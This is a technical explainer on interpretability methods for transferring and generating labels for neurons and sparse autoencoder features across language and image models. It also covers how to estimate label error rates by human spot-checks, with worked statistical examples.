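Linear regression minimises the same error as orthogonal Procrustes but can also stretch the space. With 10,000 passages its mean reciprocal rank was 0.85, and with 500,000 it fell to 0.03. Orthogonal Procrustes improved steadily with more data and already reached 0.94 with 50,000 passages, so restricting the mapping to rotations seems to make it more reliable.

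### How hard the retrieval test was

The near-perfect mean reciprocal rank of 0.97 comes from a test on only 454 neurons, all with a clear, known meaning. Puri and colleagues had removed neurons without a reliable description and any that were not the most strongly activated by their own generated passages.

The number of candidates also matters, but the paper does not state it directly. Its appendix gives the chance level for *d* candidates as *H*_d/*d*, where *H*_d is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*d*. This is 0.015 for 454 candidates, which matches the reported value, and 0.0007 for all 14,336 neurons in the layer. The correct neuron therefore seems to have been compared only with the other 453.

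Example:

If every incorrect neuron has the same small, independent chance of ranking above the correct one, a mean reciprocal rank of 0.97 among 454 neurons means that an average of 0.06 incorrect neurons rank higher. Among 14,336 neurons, about 1.9 would rank higher, and the mean reciprocal rank would fall to about 0.44.

The real figure could be higher if the few errors came from a few difficult neurons, or lower if polysemantic neurons are more likely than clear ones to be picked by mistake. Either way, the test does not show that software could pick the right neuron out of a whole layer.

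Another problem, which the paper's examples illustrate, is that a carried label may fit the new neuron only loosely. The researchers mapped a feature labelled "Dream-related phenomena and vivid experiences" into three versions of Llama and looked at the best-fitting neuron in each. In the version distilled from DeepSeek's R1 model, the example passage was about someone falling asleep on a plane and waking as it landed, so "sleep" might fit this neuron better than "dreams". For a chess feature, the example passage from one version contained moves, while the passage from another version was about the settings of a chess program. The label "chess" may be true of both neurons but too broad for each.

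In a third test, the researchers added mapped directions to the activations of GPT-2, Qwen 3B and Llama while the models were writing, to see whether the text moved towards the intended topic. They used ten topics and 32 opening phrases, and a language model judged the results. Changing a single layer brought between 24% and 55% of otherwise off-topic texts onto the topic, compared with 1% to 7% for random directions. Changing five layers of Llama at once brought 85% onto the topic.

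This is evidence that a label describing a direction's effects can still apply after the direction is transferred to another network. However, the score uses whichever strength of change worked best, and the judge accepted any literal mention of the topic, so a model that only repeated "London" would have passed.

### Model stitching

Model stitching trains a mapping between two networks' activations so that one network can continue the other's computation. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) applied it to pairs of different-sized models from the same family: two Pythia models, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each pair, they trained one mapping from the small model's residual stream to the large one's, and another in the opposite direction. Both mappings multiply the activations by a matrix and add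 a constant, so they can stretch the space as well as rotate it. Training also pushes the two mappings to undo each other.

Each mapping was tested by running the first half of one network, translating the activations, and finishing in the other network. Starting in Gemma 9B and finishing in 2B raised the prediction error by 8% compared with 2B on its own. The opposite direction raised it by 39% compared with 9B on its own, since a small network does not supply everything the large one normally uses.

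These mappings can move a whole SAE from the small network to the large one. If *f*ᵢ(*h*) is the activation of feature *i* in the small network, its activation in the large one is

*f*ᵢ′(*h*) = *f*ᵢ(*hP*↓ + *b*↓)

where *P*↓ and *b*↓ are the weights and the constant of the downward mapping. The feature's decoder vector goes through the upward mapping. Feature 700 in the large network is thus a copy of feature 700 in the small one, and software does not have to search for a match. A label about inputs then depends mainly on the downward mapping and a label about effects on the upward one. The errors in Gemma suggest that labels about inputs should survive better, but the paper did not test labels.

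The copied SAE's features all lie in a space with as many dimensions as the small network's residual stream, so it cannot represent anything the large network stores outside that space. For Gemma, the share of variation that the SAE failed to explain rose from 0.21 to 0.42. Further training repairs this, and in the Pythia pair, reaching about 90% of variation explained took 30% to 50% less computation from the copied SAE than from random weights.

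Further training also changes the features. Chen and colleagues found that copied features changed direction less than randomly initialised ones, but some may still change enough to lose their meaning. Anyone who carries labels this way should record each feature's direction before training and withdraw its label if the cosine between the old and new directions falls too low.

### Which features survive the move

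Chen and colleagues also examined single features in the two GPT-2 models. For each feature, they multiplied its activation by the amount it directly raises the score of the token that comes next. They then computed the correlation between this product for the original feature and for its copy over many tokens. A high correlation means the two are active in the same places and push the output in similar ways.

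How well a feature transferred depended on its kind. A language model rewrote sentences to change their content but keep their structure, for example by turning a list of fruit into a list of pets. Features active on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, counted as structural. The rest, such as one for food, counted as semantic. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while many semantic features transferred either very well or badly. An average over all features would hide this variation, so each semantic label needs its own test.

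Some features kept a specialised role after the move. Two features that influence how certain the model is about the next token kept their characteristic properties. A third, which weakened an attention head in GPT-2 small, also weakened a head in GPT-2 medium but strengthened another one there. The label "switches off attention" would be true of the copy but incomplete, and nobody would notice without looking at the other heads.

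Directions for changing the output also transferred unevenly. The researchers calculated directions that make one Gemma model answer in a given European language and moved them to the other model. They worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, and tended to work better for common languages.

### One dictionary for several networks

Researchers can also train one list of features on several networks at once, instead of translating between finished SAEs. A crosscoder calculates a single activation for each feature from all the networks together, and it has a separate decoder vector for that feature in each network. A universal SAE has a separate encoder and decoder for each network but one shared list of features. Its training favors features that, when calculated from one network, can reconstruct the activations of the others.

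When two networks share a feature, a person needs to label it only once. In a crosscoder, the lengths of the feature's decoder vectors, one for each network, show whether both networks use it. If the "chess" feature has a vector of length 1.0 in one network and 0.05 in the other, it belongs almost entirely to the first, and its label should not carry over to the second. Even if the lengths are equal, the feature may mean different things in the two networks, because the vectors may have different effects.

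Joint training produces new features, so labels that people confirmed for an older SAE do not apply to them. Adding another network later also requires more training, which Puri and colleagues give as a reason to prefer a simple mapping.

### Fine-tuned networks

Carrying labels is easiest when the subject network is a fine-tuned version of the reference network. Fine-tuning adjusts the reference network's trained weights, for instance to turn a text predictor into a chat assistant, so unit 4,000 in the new version is the natural counterpart of unit 4,000 in the old one. If each network has 100,000 units, software compares 100,000 pairs instead of 10 billion, and chance matches are much less of a problem.

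An SAE can often move to another network without any mapping. In the title of a 2024 post cited by Chen and colleagues, Connor Kissane and others report that SAEs "usually" transfer between base and chat models.

Atlas-Alignment offers indirect support. Its average precision for the instruction-tuned Llama was within 0.01 of the original's in each of the five layers tested. For the version distilled from R1, it was 0.02 to 0.03 lower than the original's. But the paper calculated a new mapping for each version, so the similar scores do not prove that labels could stay in place without one.

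Carried-over labels could still be wrong where they involve behavior that fine-tuning was meant to change. The digit network that learned to answer "9" when it saw a black diamond looked almost unchanged on ordinary pictures. Comparing the old and new units only on general text could likewise miss a change. The comparison should also include material close to the fine-tuning data, such as conversations in the new chat format and requests that the new model refuses. A unit whose activations differ on this material loses its label until a person has looked at it.

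### Choosing a route

| Subject network | Route | What receives the label |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from the reference network | Copy, then compare each unit with its original | The same unit |
| Same family, different size | Model stitching | A copied SAE feature |
| Unrelated, labels needed for single neurons | One-to-one matching with a minimum correlation | A neuron |
| Unrelated, without an SAE of its own | Orthogonal Procrustes | A direction |
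| Several networks, no labels yet | Joint dictionary | A shared feature |

One-to-one matching gives the most specific result, since each label goes to a single neuron that a person can look up and check like any other. The search can also find no match, which is useful when the subject network has no counterpart. The drawbacks are low coverage and, for large networks, a long calculation. Dravid and colleagues needed about 4 GPU-hours for a pair of small language models and 192 for a pair with 30 billion parameters.

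A mapping can carry far more labels, but it always returns a result. Orthogonal Procrustes will produce a direction for "chess" even if the subject network has nothing that corresponds to it. A mapping therefore needs its own rule for when to withhold a label, based on testing each label on passages that weren't used to fit the mapping.

Example:

In an invented example, three mapped labels have average precisions of 0.85 for "chess", 0.60 for "French" and 0.12 for "sarcasm", with a mean of 0.52. If each label must reach at least 0.5, only "chess" and "French" can move to the subject network. All three could move if the minimum applied only to the mean.

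The two approaches also work well together. Software can use a mapping to propose a direction for each label, then look for a single neuron or SAE feature that lies close to that direction and correlates with the original unit. If it finds one, it assigns the label to that neuron or feature. If it finds none but the direction passes its own test, it keeps the label on the direction.

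## Training a model to label the remaining units

A similarity graph can only give a unit a label that some seed already has, so if no seed is labelled "coffee", no coffee unit can receive that label. The alternative is to train a model on the labelled units. The model learns to write a label from information about a unit, such as the images that activate it or its direction in activation space, and then writes labels for the remaining units.

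Such a model can write labels that no seed has. After training on seeds labelled "red cars" and "blue flowers", it might label a new unit "red flowers". It can also label units that have no close neighbour among the seeds.

Errors are harder to trace when a trained model assigns the labels than when they spread through a graph. Software can follow a graph's edges from a wrong seed and withdraw every label that came from it, but each label used to train a model changes weights that affect all the labels it produces. The closest substitute for tracing is to retrain the model without the suspect seeds and see which labels change.

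### MILAN and its human descriptions

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, an early system of this kind for image networks. For each of about 20,000 units from seven networks, the researchers collected the 15 images that activated the unit most and highlighted the activating regions. Three crowd workers per unit described what the regions had in common.

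From these descriptions, MILAN learned two probabilities. The first, *p*(*d* | *E*), is the probability that a person would give description *d* to a set of regions *E*. The second, *p*(*d*), is the probability that a person would use *d* for any unit at all. MILAN then looks for the description with the highest value of

log *p*(*d* | *E*) − 0.2 log *p*(*d*)

The second term favours descriptions that people rarely use for other units.

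Example:

Suppose the probability of "animals" is 0.10 for this set of regions and 0.05 for units in general. For "dog heads", the probabilities are 0.08 and 0.001. "Animals" scores −1.70 and "dog heads" −1.14, so MILAN chooses "dog heads", although people would use "animals" slightly more often for these regions.

The researchers tested MILAN on networks they had left out of its training by measuring how similar its labels were to the human descriptions. On a scale where identical texts score 1, MILAN's labels scored 0.31 to 0.38 on four networks, compared with 0.21 to 0.25 for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of concepts. The researchers called these tests a sanity check rather than direct evidence that the labels are reliable.

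MILAN did poorly on some concepts that were missing from its training data. For example, people described one unit as responding to "sea life", but MILAN's description was "similar color patterns".

Another experiment tested the labels by using them to choose which units to remove from a network, rather than by comparing them to human descriptions. The researchers trained the network on pictures, half of which had the name of the object written in a corner, then tested it on pictures with random names written on them. Removing 13 units whose labels mentioned text, words or letters raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. Removing units by the same procedure without using the labels raised it by less than one point.

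*DeViL* (2023) later trained another labelling model on the same human descriptions. But *CoSy* (2024) points out that MILAN's need for a dataset of such descriptions limits its use on other tasks.

### SAEVerbalizer

*SAEVerbalizer* needs no activating examples when it labels a feature. The only information it receives about the feature is its decoder vector, which it turns into a label in three steps:

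1. A language model, the verbalizer, reads a fixed prompt that ends with "The target concept is:".
2. At one layer, software adds the decoder vector to the activations at the last four tokens of the prompt.
3. The later layers process the changed activations, and the model writes a short label.

If *h* is the activation at one of these tokens and *v* is the decoder vector, step 2 replaces *h* with

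*h*′ = *h* + α*n* · *v*/‖*v*‖

where *n* is the average length of the activations at the four tokens and α is normally 0.2. Every feature therefore changes the activations by the same amount, and only the direction differs. Training adjusts the layers after this point and leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

The training labels came from Neuronpedia, where a language model had written them based on texts that strongly activated each feature. Since many of these labels are wrong, a second language model kept only those that were specific and fitted a clear pattern in the texts. The researchers checked 50 of the remaining labels and found them generally consistent with the texts. They trained verbalizers on 12,000, 24,000 or 48,000 labelled features.

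A language model judged, yes or no, whether each new label matched the feature's Neuronpedia label. It also accepted broader, narrower and closely associated labels, so "animals" could count as a match for "dog heads". Before training, the model being trained matched only 1.2% to 2.5% of the labels, so the judge did not accept labels indiscriminately.

The table shows the percentage of matches. The standard test used 1,000 features whose labels had passed the same filter as the training labels, and the strict test used 1,000 whose labels had passed a stricter one. The last column covers 200 features from the beginning of the dictionary whose labels also passed the stricter filter. SAE training gives priority to these early features.

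| Features | Verbalizer | Standard | Strict | Strict, early features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, same SAE | 27B, 48,000 labels | 52.3 | 56.1 | 80.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B, another SAE | 27B, 48,000 labels | 64.4 | 65.9 | 56.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1B, 24,000 labels | 17.6 | 14.7 | 35.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 27B with adapter | 18.2 | 17.4 | 39.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4B, 24,000 labels | 37.6 | 39.4 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27B with adapter | 32.8 | 32.1 | 49.0 |

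The second SAE describes the same layer of the same network, so many of its features may point in nearly the same directions as features from the first. The verbalizer's training data may therefore have included close copies of them.

To label features from a smaller model, the researchers trained an adapter on ordinary text. Like the mapping in *Atlas-Alignment*, it translates directions from one network's activation space to another's, but the verbalizer then writes a new label instead of reusing an existing one. The adapter did slightly better than a verbalizer trained on the model's own features for the 1B model, but worse for the 4B model. The researchers also used the early features to choose which version of each adapter to keep, so the last column may overstate how well the adapters work. All three models belong to the Gemma 3 family and divide text into the same tokens, so these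 results do not show that adapters work between unrelated models.

A verbalizer trained on only 1,500 labels reached 36.4%, 41.3% and 74.0% on the three tests, which is the most encouraging result for human labelling.

Example:

At five minutes each, confirming 48,000 labels would take 4,000 hours, while confirming 1,500 would take 125. People would also have to inspect features that turn out to have no clear meaning. If 45 in every 200 features have a clear meaning, as in the sample of Neuronpedia features from another layer of this model, people would have to inspect about 6,700 features to find 1,500 they can label, which would take roughly 560 hours.

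Like a mapping between networks, a verbalizer always returns a result, even when there is nothing to describe. The researchers reversed the direction of some decoder vectors. In a standard SAE, activations are never negative, so a reversed vector does not represent a feature. For one reversed "lessons" feature, the verbalizer still wrote "lesson plan". A verbalizer therefore also needs a rule for when to give no label.

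### Comparison with copying the nearest label

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared a trained model with a simple form of label spreading, which copies the label of the most similar training feature. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to label its own SAE features from their vectors, using Neuronpedia labels. A language model then rated how close each method's labels were to Neuronpedia's on 1,550 other features. The trained model scored 76.2 out of 100, and copying scored 58.5.

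The trained model also needed fewer labels than copying did. With about 1,000 labels per layer, or 0.8% of the training set, it scored about 54, nearly as high as copying scored with the whole set.

The comparison gives the trained model one advantage, because copying always used the nearest seed, however distant. Requiring a minimum similarity would have left the weakest matches unlabelled. The experiment therefore shows that training works better when every feature must receive a label, but not which method is more accurate for features that closely resemble a seed.

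### Rewarding labels that activate the feature

A model trained only to imitate labels also learns their mistakes. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, tried to correct this by testing labels on the network itself. They first trained a model on Neuronpedia labels, then improved it as follows:

1. The model writes several labels for a feature.
2. Another language model writes texts that fit each label.
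3. Software runs the texts through the network and records the feature's highest activation for each label.
4. Training makes the label with the highest activation more likely, and a plausible label with a lower activation less likely.

The researchers repeated this once with the improved model. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, texts written from the trained model's labels activated the labeled feature 46.1% of the time, compared with 21.0% for the default Neuronpedia labels and 40.0% for labels written by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

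One feature's default label was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", and a text written from that label did not activate the feature at all. The new label named the Dart programming language and some of its components, and a text written from it activated the feature strongly.

Like the earlier test on generated pictures, this reward can favour a label that is too narrow. The model labelled another feature as responding to film titles containing "Hates". A text with three such titles activated the feature strongly, but the word "Hates" might also activate it outside film titles.

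### Labels from written accounts of activations

A 2026 forum post describes an attempt to improve labels by giving the labelling model a different kind of input. The author used a natural language autoencoder, a system from Anthropic that turns a layer's activations into a written account of what they represent. For each of 40 features of Gemma 3 27B, the author collected the texts that most activated the feature, ran the autoencoder on the activations, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise the resulting accounts in a label. For comparison, Claude also wrote labels directly from the five most strongly activating texts.

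Another model then used each label to decide which of 20 texts activated the feature. Its accuracy was close to chance with both kinds of label. In a separate test, about 40% of the labels were closer in meaning to texts that did not activate the feature than to those that did.

The author concluded that the new method had failed, but also questioned the scoring. The scoring used texts ranked sixth to fifteenth by activation, which often had little to do with the top five. For one feature, the top three texts mentioned the online shop Redbubble, while the eighth was about an Indian bandit. The author also objected to scoring all features in the same way, and proposed first sorting them by whether they depend on the current token, predict the next one or reflect a whole passage. People would then concentrate on the features that fit none of these groups.

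Features without a clear meaning may explain much of the result. If only 22.5% of features have a clear meaning, and good labels give 90% accuracy on these but 50% on the rest, the average is 59%. A useful labelling method could therefore look almost worthless unless researchers report accuracy separately for clear and unclear features.

### Who wrote the training labels

| System | Source of the training labels | Main test |
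|---|---|---|
| MILAN | Crowd workers | Similarity to human descriptions |
| *SAEVerbalizer* | A language model, with filtering by another | Agreement with machine-written labels |
| Li and colleagues | A language model | Agreement with machine-written labels |
| He and colleagues | A language model, then the system's own labels, selected by activation | Activation by texts written from the label |
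| Forum experiment | None for the labelling step | Recognition of activating texts by a model |

None of these systems learned from labels that people had confirmed with the tests a seed should pass. MILAN's labels came closest, but the crowd workers who wrote them saw only the examples that activated each unit most strongly. Their descriptions can therefore be wrong in the same way as machine-written ones. For example, a worker might write "spider" for a unit that responds to webs.

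When a model wrote the reference labels, a high score shows that another model can reproduce them, including their errors. A low score is also hard to interpret. Li and colleagues examined 100 labels that received the lowest possible rating. They attributed about 27% of these ratings to mistakes by the trained model and 43.5% to poor reference labels. For example, one feature responded to phrases such as "rather than". The trained model correctly labeled it as responding to comparisons and contrasts, but the reference label was about technical terms.

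This review covered only labels that disagreed with the reference. If both labels had been wrong in the same way, they would have received a high rating and nobody would have examined them. A person also checked the ratings, but by comparing the labels with each other, which cannot show whether either label fits the feature.

### Holding out whole concepts

Even with human-confirmed labels, test scores can be too high if similar units appear in both the training and test sets. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes five features in one SAE that all respond broadly to coffee and whose descriptions do not reliably tell them apart. If four are in the training set and the fifth is in the test set, a model can label the fifth correctly by copying a label from one of the other four. *SAEVerbalizer* kept its training and test features separate, but did not separate them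 by concept.

A stricter test would hold out every unit for a concept:

1. People confirm labels for a large sample of units, using near misses and ordinary inputs. They also record which units have no clear meaning.
2. Software groups units that have similar labels, directions or activations. People check the groups, because two coffee units may have differently worded labels.
3. The researchers set aside whole groups at random. If "coffee" is among them, they remove every coffee unit from the training set, including those in other layers and SAEs.
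4. They train the model on the rest. It labels the units they set aside, or abstains.
5. People test these labels on new inputs without knowing which method produced them. For units with no clear meaning, abstention is the correct answer.

The researchers should run label propagation on the same units and also test both methods on units chosen without regard to concept.

Example:

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 units, 800 have a near copy in the training set. The model and copying each label 95% of these correctly. The model also labels 30% of the other 200 correctly, while copying gets none right. Overall, the model scores 82% and copying scores 76%. When the researchers hold out whole concepts, the model scores 30% and copying scores 0%.

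*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compared SAEs trained with and without pictures of tench. With the pictures, one feature detected tench with an F1 score of 0.98 (F1 combines precision and recall). Without them, the best combination of features reached 0.80. The experiment did not test labels, but it suggests that a system can partly recover a concept missing from its training data.

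If most of the units that still need labels are near copies of seeds, the 82% score is the better guide to how the model will do on them. In that case, copying the seeds' labels would work almost as well, and the copied labels would be easier to trace. If many of the units represent new concepts, the 30% score is the better guide for those units.

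## Spot-checking the spread labels

A spot-check estimates the label error rate, which is the share of spread labels that a correct human check would reject. People check a few hundred of the many thousands of labels, so the estimate depends on how they choose those labels and how well they judge them.

### The procedure

1. Fix the rules. Before anyone looks at a unit, the team writes down what makes a label wrong, for example label precision or recall below 0.7, and how many units people will check.
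2. Draw units at random from the full list of spread labels.
3. Collect inputs for each unit. Some should activate it strongly, some moderately and some weakly. Others should leave it silent, and these should include near misses.
4. Hide the hints. The rater sees the label and the inputs, but not the similarity score, the seed or the number of hops.
5. Record "accept", "reject" or "unsure", with a short reason.
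6. Ask a second person to judge part of the sample without seeing the first person's verdicts.

*Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) describes a similar protocol for checking a machine's verdicts on proofs. The researchers fixed the machine's outputs and the sampling before looking at any human verdict, and a second person independently judged 30% of the sample.

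The random draw has to include labels with very high similarity scores. A fur detector that correlates at 0.95 with a "dog heads" seed would get the wrong label, and checking only low-scoring labels would miss the mistake. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), which deals with historical documents, calls the frequency of such undetected mistakes the "silent error rate". Its method monitors this rate by having people check a random subset of the cases that software has already accepted.

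*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a usable method for choosing the inputs. For each feature, it takes up to 50 examples from across the whole range of the feature's activations, 50 random examples on which the feature is silent, and up to 50 silent examples on which a feature with a similar decoder vector is active. Language models wrote and tested the labels in that study, but people could use the same selection. Inputs that activate the unit but not its seed are also worth adding when checking a spread label, because the label is most likely to fail there.

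Raters tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. In *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark about comments on proposed US regulations, a person agreed with 97 of the 102 machine labels they could judge. The paper notes that this was not a blind test, since the person saw each label first. A spot-check cannot hide the spread label completely, but it can show a second label beside it. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) showed experts two labels in random order, one from a model and one from the original dataset, and let them choose either, both or neither. In a spot-check, the second label could be the one with the second-highest score.

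The results should list "unsure" verdicts separately. If people accept 273 labels, reject 12 and are unsure about 15, the sample's error rate is 4% if all the unsure labels are right and 9% if all are wrong.

### What 300 checks can show

Suppose software has spread 100,000 labels and people check 300 of them, drawn at random. For now, assume that the raters make no mistakes.

If they find no errors, the label error rate is probably low but may not be zero. With an error rate of *e*, the chance that all 300 labels are right is

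(1 − *e*)³⁰⁰

Suppose a team checks 300 randomly chosen labels out of 100,000 and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of this result is about (1 − *e*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *e* is about 1%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%, which still allows up to about 1,000 wrong labels. For a sample of *n* labels with no errors, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

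If 12 of the 300 checked labels are wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 4%, or 4,000 wrong labels overall. The 95% interval runs from about 2.3% to 6.9%, or 2,300 to 6,900 wrong labels. Narrowing it to about one percentage point either side would take some 1,500 checks. At five minutes each, that is 125 hours of work instead of 25.

The number of checks needed depends on the precision the team needs and hardly at all on the length of the list. For example, 300 checks estimate the error rate almost as precisely for 10 million labels as for 100,000. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) used a standard formula to set the size of its human review at 293 of 1,220 records, with a margin of error of five percentage points. For 100,000 records, the same formula gives 383. But a margin of five points is of little use when the error rate itself is about 4%.

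### Sampling by label, similarity and hops

A random sample can miss the labels that matter most. If 20 of the 100,000 units carry the label "melanoma", a random sample of 300 units has about a 94% chance of containing none of them.

The team should therefore divide the spread labels into groups by label, similarity and number of hops, and sample each group separately. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* did this by label. Experts checked every item with a less frequent label and at most 10 items for each more frequent label.

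Such a sample contains too many rare and doubtful cases to represent the whole list, so each group's error rate must count in proportion to the group's size:

*e* = Σ (*N*_g/*N*) *e*_g

Here *N*_g is the number of labels in group *g*, *e*_g is the error rate in that group's sample, and *N* is the total number of labels.

Example:

In an invented spot-check, people examine 320 labels from four groups.

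| Group | Labels | Checked | Wrong | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hop, similarity above 0.9 | 70,000 | 100 | 1 | 700 |
| One hop, lower similarity | 20,000 | 100 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Two or more hops | 9,980 | 100 | 20 | 1,996 |
| "Melanoma" | 20 | 20 | 3 | 3 |

People rejected 29 of the 320 labels they checked, or 9.1%, but the estimated error rate for the whole list is 3.7%. More than half of the wrong labels were spread over two or more hops. Removing all labels spread that far would lower the error rate to about 1.9% and reduce coverage by a tenth.

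In a simpler design, people review the doubtful cases as well as a random sample, but researchers estimate the error in unreviewed records from the random sample alone. The study of agent skills used this design, with people reviewing all 35 records that had at least one low-confidence label.

In that random sample, the reviewers added 136 labels the software had missed and removed only 30. A spot-check of spread labels can't reveal missing labels because it covers only units that have one. A second, smaller sample should come from the units the software left unlabelled.

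### When raters make mistakes

Raters can pass wrong labels and reject right ones. If they pass a share *m* of the wrong labels and reject a share *f* of the right ones, the share they reject is

*q* = *e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose 4% of the spread labels are wrong, and raters pass 10% of wrong labels and reject 5% of right ones. They will reject 0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 8.4% of the labels, more than twice the true error rate. Over half of these rejections are mistakes, because there are far more right labels than wrong ones.

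If the team knows *m* and *f*, it can solve for the true rate:

*e* = (*q* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

Example:

The same raters reject 25 of 300 labels, or 8.3%, so the corrected estimate of the error rate is (0.083 − 0.05)/0.85 = 3.9%. The 95% interval for the share they reject is 5.7% to 12.0%, which becomes 0.8% to 8.2% after the correction. This is much wider than the interval would be with perfect raters, even though the calculation treats *m* and *f* as exactly known.

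To measure *m* and *f*, the team can mix seed units into the sample, some with their confirmed label and others with a deliberately wrong one. The wrong labels should be plausible, such as "wolves" for a dog unit, because an obviously wrong label like "bus" would make raters look more careful than they are.

A high agreement rate between raters is weaker evidence than it seems. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the plausibility of a system's interpretations of 40 SAE features, without seeing the system's scores or each other's ratings. They agreed on 92.5% of the pass-or-fail verdicts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.826 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In a spot-check where both raters accept nearly every label, about the same agreement rate could arise by chance. Two raters who each rejected 4% of the labels at random would agree 92.3% of the time.

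### What crowdsourced ratings cost

In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for a cheaper way to have people judge machine-written labels for neurons in two image networks. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk rated the labels.

Earlier studies mostly asked people whether a label matched the images that activated a neuron most strongly. This does not show whether the label also fits images that activate the neuron weakly, or whether every image that fits the label activates the neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) reports that many common scores fail simple sanity checks. The newer study uses a score that passes these checks, the correlation over all images between the neuron's activation and whether the image fits the label.

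This score is expensive because people have to judge every image. With 50,000 images, three workers per image and $0.004 per judgment, scoring one neuron-label pair costs about $600. Checking 300 spread labels this way would cost $180,000.

A small random sample of images takes less work to check but usually contains too few that fit the label. If 50 of the 50,000 images fit, a sample of 180 will contain 0.18 of them on average. The researchers therefore used importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and then gives each of them less weight. The correlation is the average of *a*ᵢ*c*ᵢ over all images, where *a*ᵢ is the neuron's activation on image *i* and *c*ᵢ records whether the image fits the label, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best plan is to draw each image with a probability proportional to the absolute value of *a*ᵢ*c*ᵢ.

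Nobody knows *c*ᵢ before people have judged the images. SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, supplies a guess. The probability of drawing image *x* is then

*q*(*x*) = 0.8 *q*_SigLIP(*x*) + 0.2 *p*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is the probability in an ordinary random sample. Each judgment counts with weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). The second term gives every image some chance of selection, even if SigLIP is wrong about it, and keeps any weight from rising above 5.

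Example:

A simplified version of the method can estimate how many of 10,000 photographs show a spider web. A model picks out 200 likely ones. People judge 50 chosen at random from these and 50 from the other 9,800, and find 24 webs in the first group and none in the second. Each likely photograph was 25 times as likely to be chosen as in an ordinary random sample, so each web found in that group counts as 1/25. The 24 webs therefore add up to 24/25, and dividing by the 100 photographs judged gives an estimate of 0.96%, or 96 of the 10,000 photographs. An ordinary random sample of 100 would have contained about one web.

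Importance sampling reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13. The researchers also changed how they combined the workers' answers. Taking the majority answer works badly for rare concepts, because most of the images are ones that workers can only get wrong by saying yes. Bayes' rule takes this into account. If each worker is wrong with probability η, then

odds that the image fits = prior odds × ((1 − η)/η)^(yes − no)

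where "yes" and "no" are the numbers of workers who gave each answer.

Example:

Oikarinen and colleagues estimated the workers' error rate, η, at about 23%. Suppose 5% of images fit the label. If two of three workers say an image fits, the probability that it does is only 15%. If all three say so, it is 66%. SigLIP can supply a starting probability for each image to replace the 5%. If it gives 50%, two yes answers out of three raise the probability to 77%.

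This pooling cut the number of ratings needed per image to about a third. Together, the two techniques made the evaluation about 40 times cheaper. The main study cost $2,160 and covered 1,000 neuron-label pairs, with 180 images per pair and three ratings per image. At that price per pair, rating 300 spread labels would cost about $650.

The pooling formula assumes that workers make mistakes independently and at the same rate, but an ambiguous label can mislead all of them at once. The rate also varies between studies, so a team should measure it on its own labels. An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), estimated it at 13% from a test on five neurons, while the later estimate of 23% came from ten.

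Cheap ratings are also better for estimating averages across units than for judging single units. In a test on neurons with known concepts, the estimated correlation was off by about 20% on average, even with 180 images and three ratings per image. Agreement among crowd workers in that test was only 0.40 (kappa), compared with 0.77 among three of the researchers. If one rejection can lead to withdrawing hundreds of labels, a few careful raters may be worth the extra cost.

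The best labelling method in the main study reached an average correlation of only about 0.2. A team that uses this score must set the lowest correlation it will accept before seeing the results, or it may lower that threshold afterwards.

### Letting software choose what people check

Software could look for wrong labels automatically, for example by flagging units whose labels differ from their neighbours'. This works only if wrong labels are rare and scattered. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examined 400,000 labels on scanned documents and found frequent errors that followed consistent patterns. A model trained on such labels learns the errors and gives them high confidence scores, so the researchers concluded that finding the error rate required human review. A similarity graph has the same weakness. If a wrong seed has given a whole group of fur units the label "dog heads", their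 labels all match and none is flagged.

A language model could do at least part of the raters' work. In *C²R* (2026), three people and GPT-5-mini predicted when SAE features would be active. The model agreed with the people on 97.3% of the predictions, but the resulting scores had a correlation of only 0.74. The model may therefore be good enough to compare two spreading methods over many features, but less reliable for deciding whether a single label is wrong.

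Software can also choose which labels people review. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses the labelling model's confidence to make this choice, trying to keep the overall error rate at a chosen target. When a person reviews a label, their answer replaces the machine's. On four labelling tasks, error rates generally stayed close to the target. For spread labels, the similarity score could serve as the confidence, and the error-rate guarantee would hold even if that score were inaccurate. But the method counts a label as wrong when it differs from the human answer, so it can't correct for the rater's mistakes.

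### After a rejection

A second person should confirm a rejection before anyone acts on it. Under the rater error rates assumed earlier, only 43% of the labels one person rejects are wrong, compared with 93% of the labels two people independently reject.

The team then takes four steps:

1. Remove the label from the unit. If a person can find and confirm the right one, it becomes a new seed label.
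2. Trace the path. Software lists the seed, every unit in between and the similarity at each hop, and a person checks them in turn until the fault is clear.
3. Recheck the units that received the label in the same way.
4. Draw a fresh sample from the corrected list.

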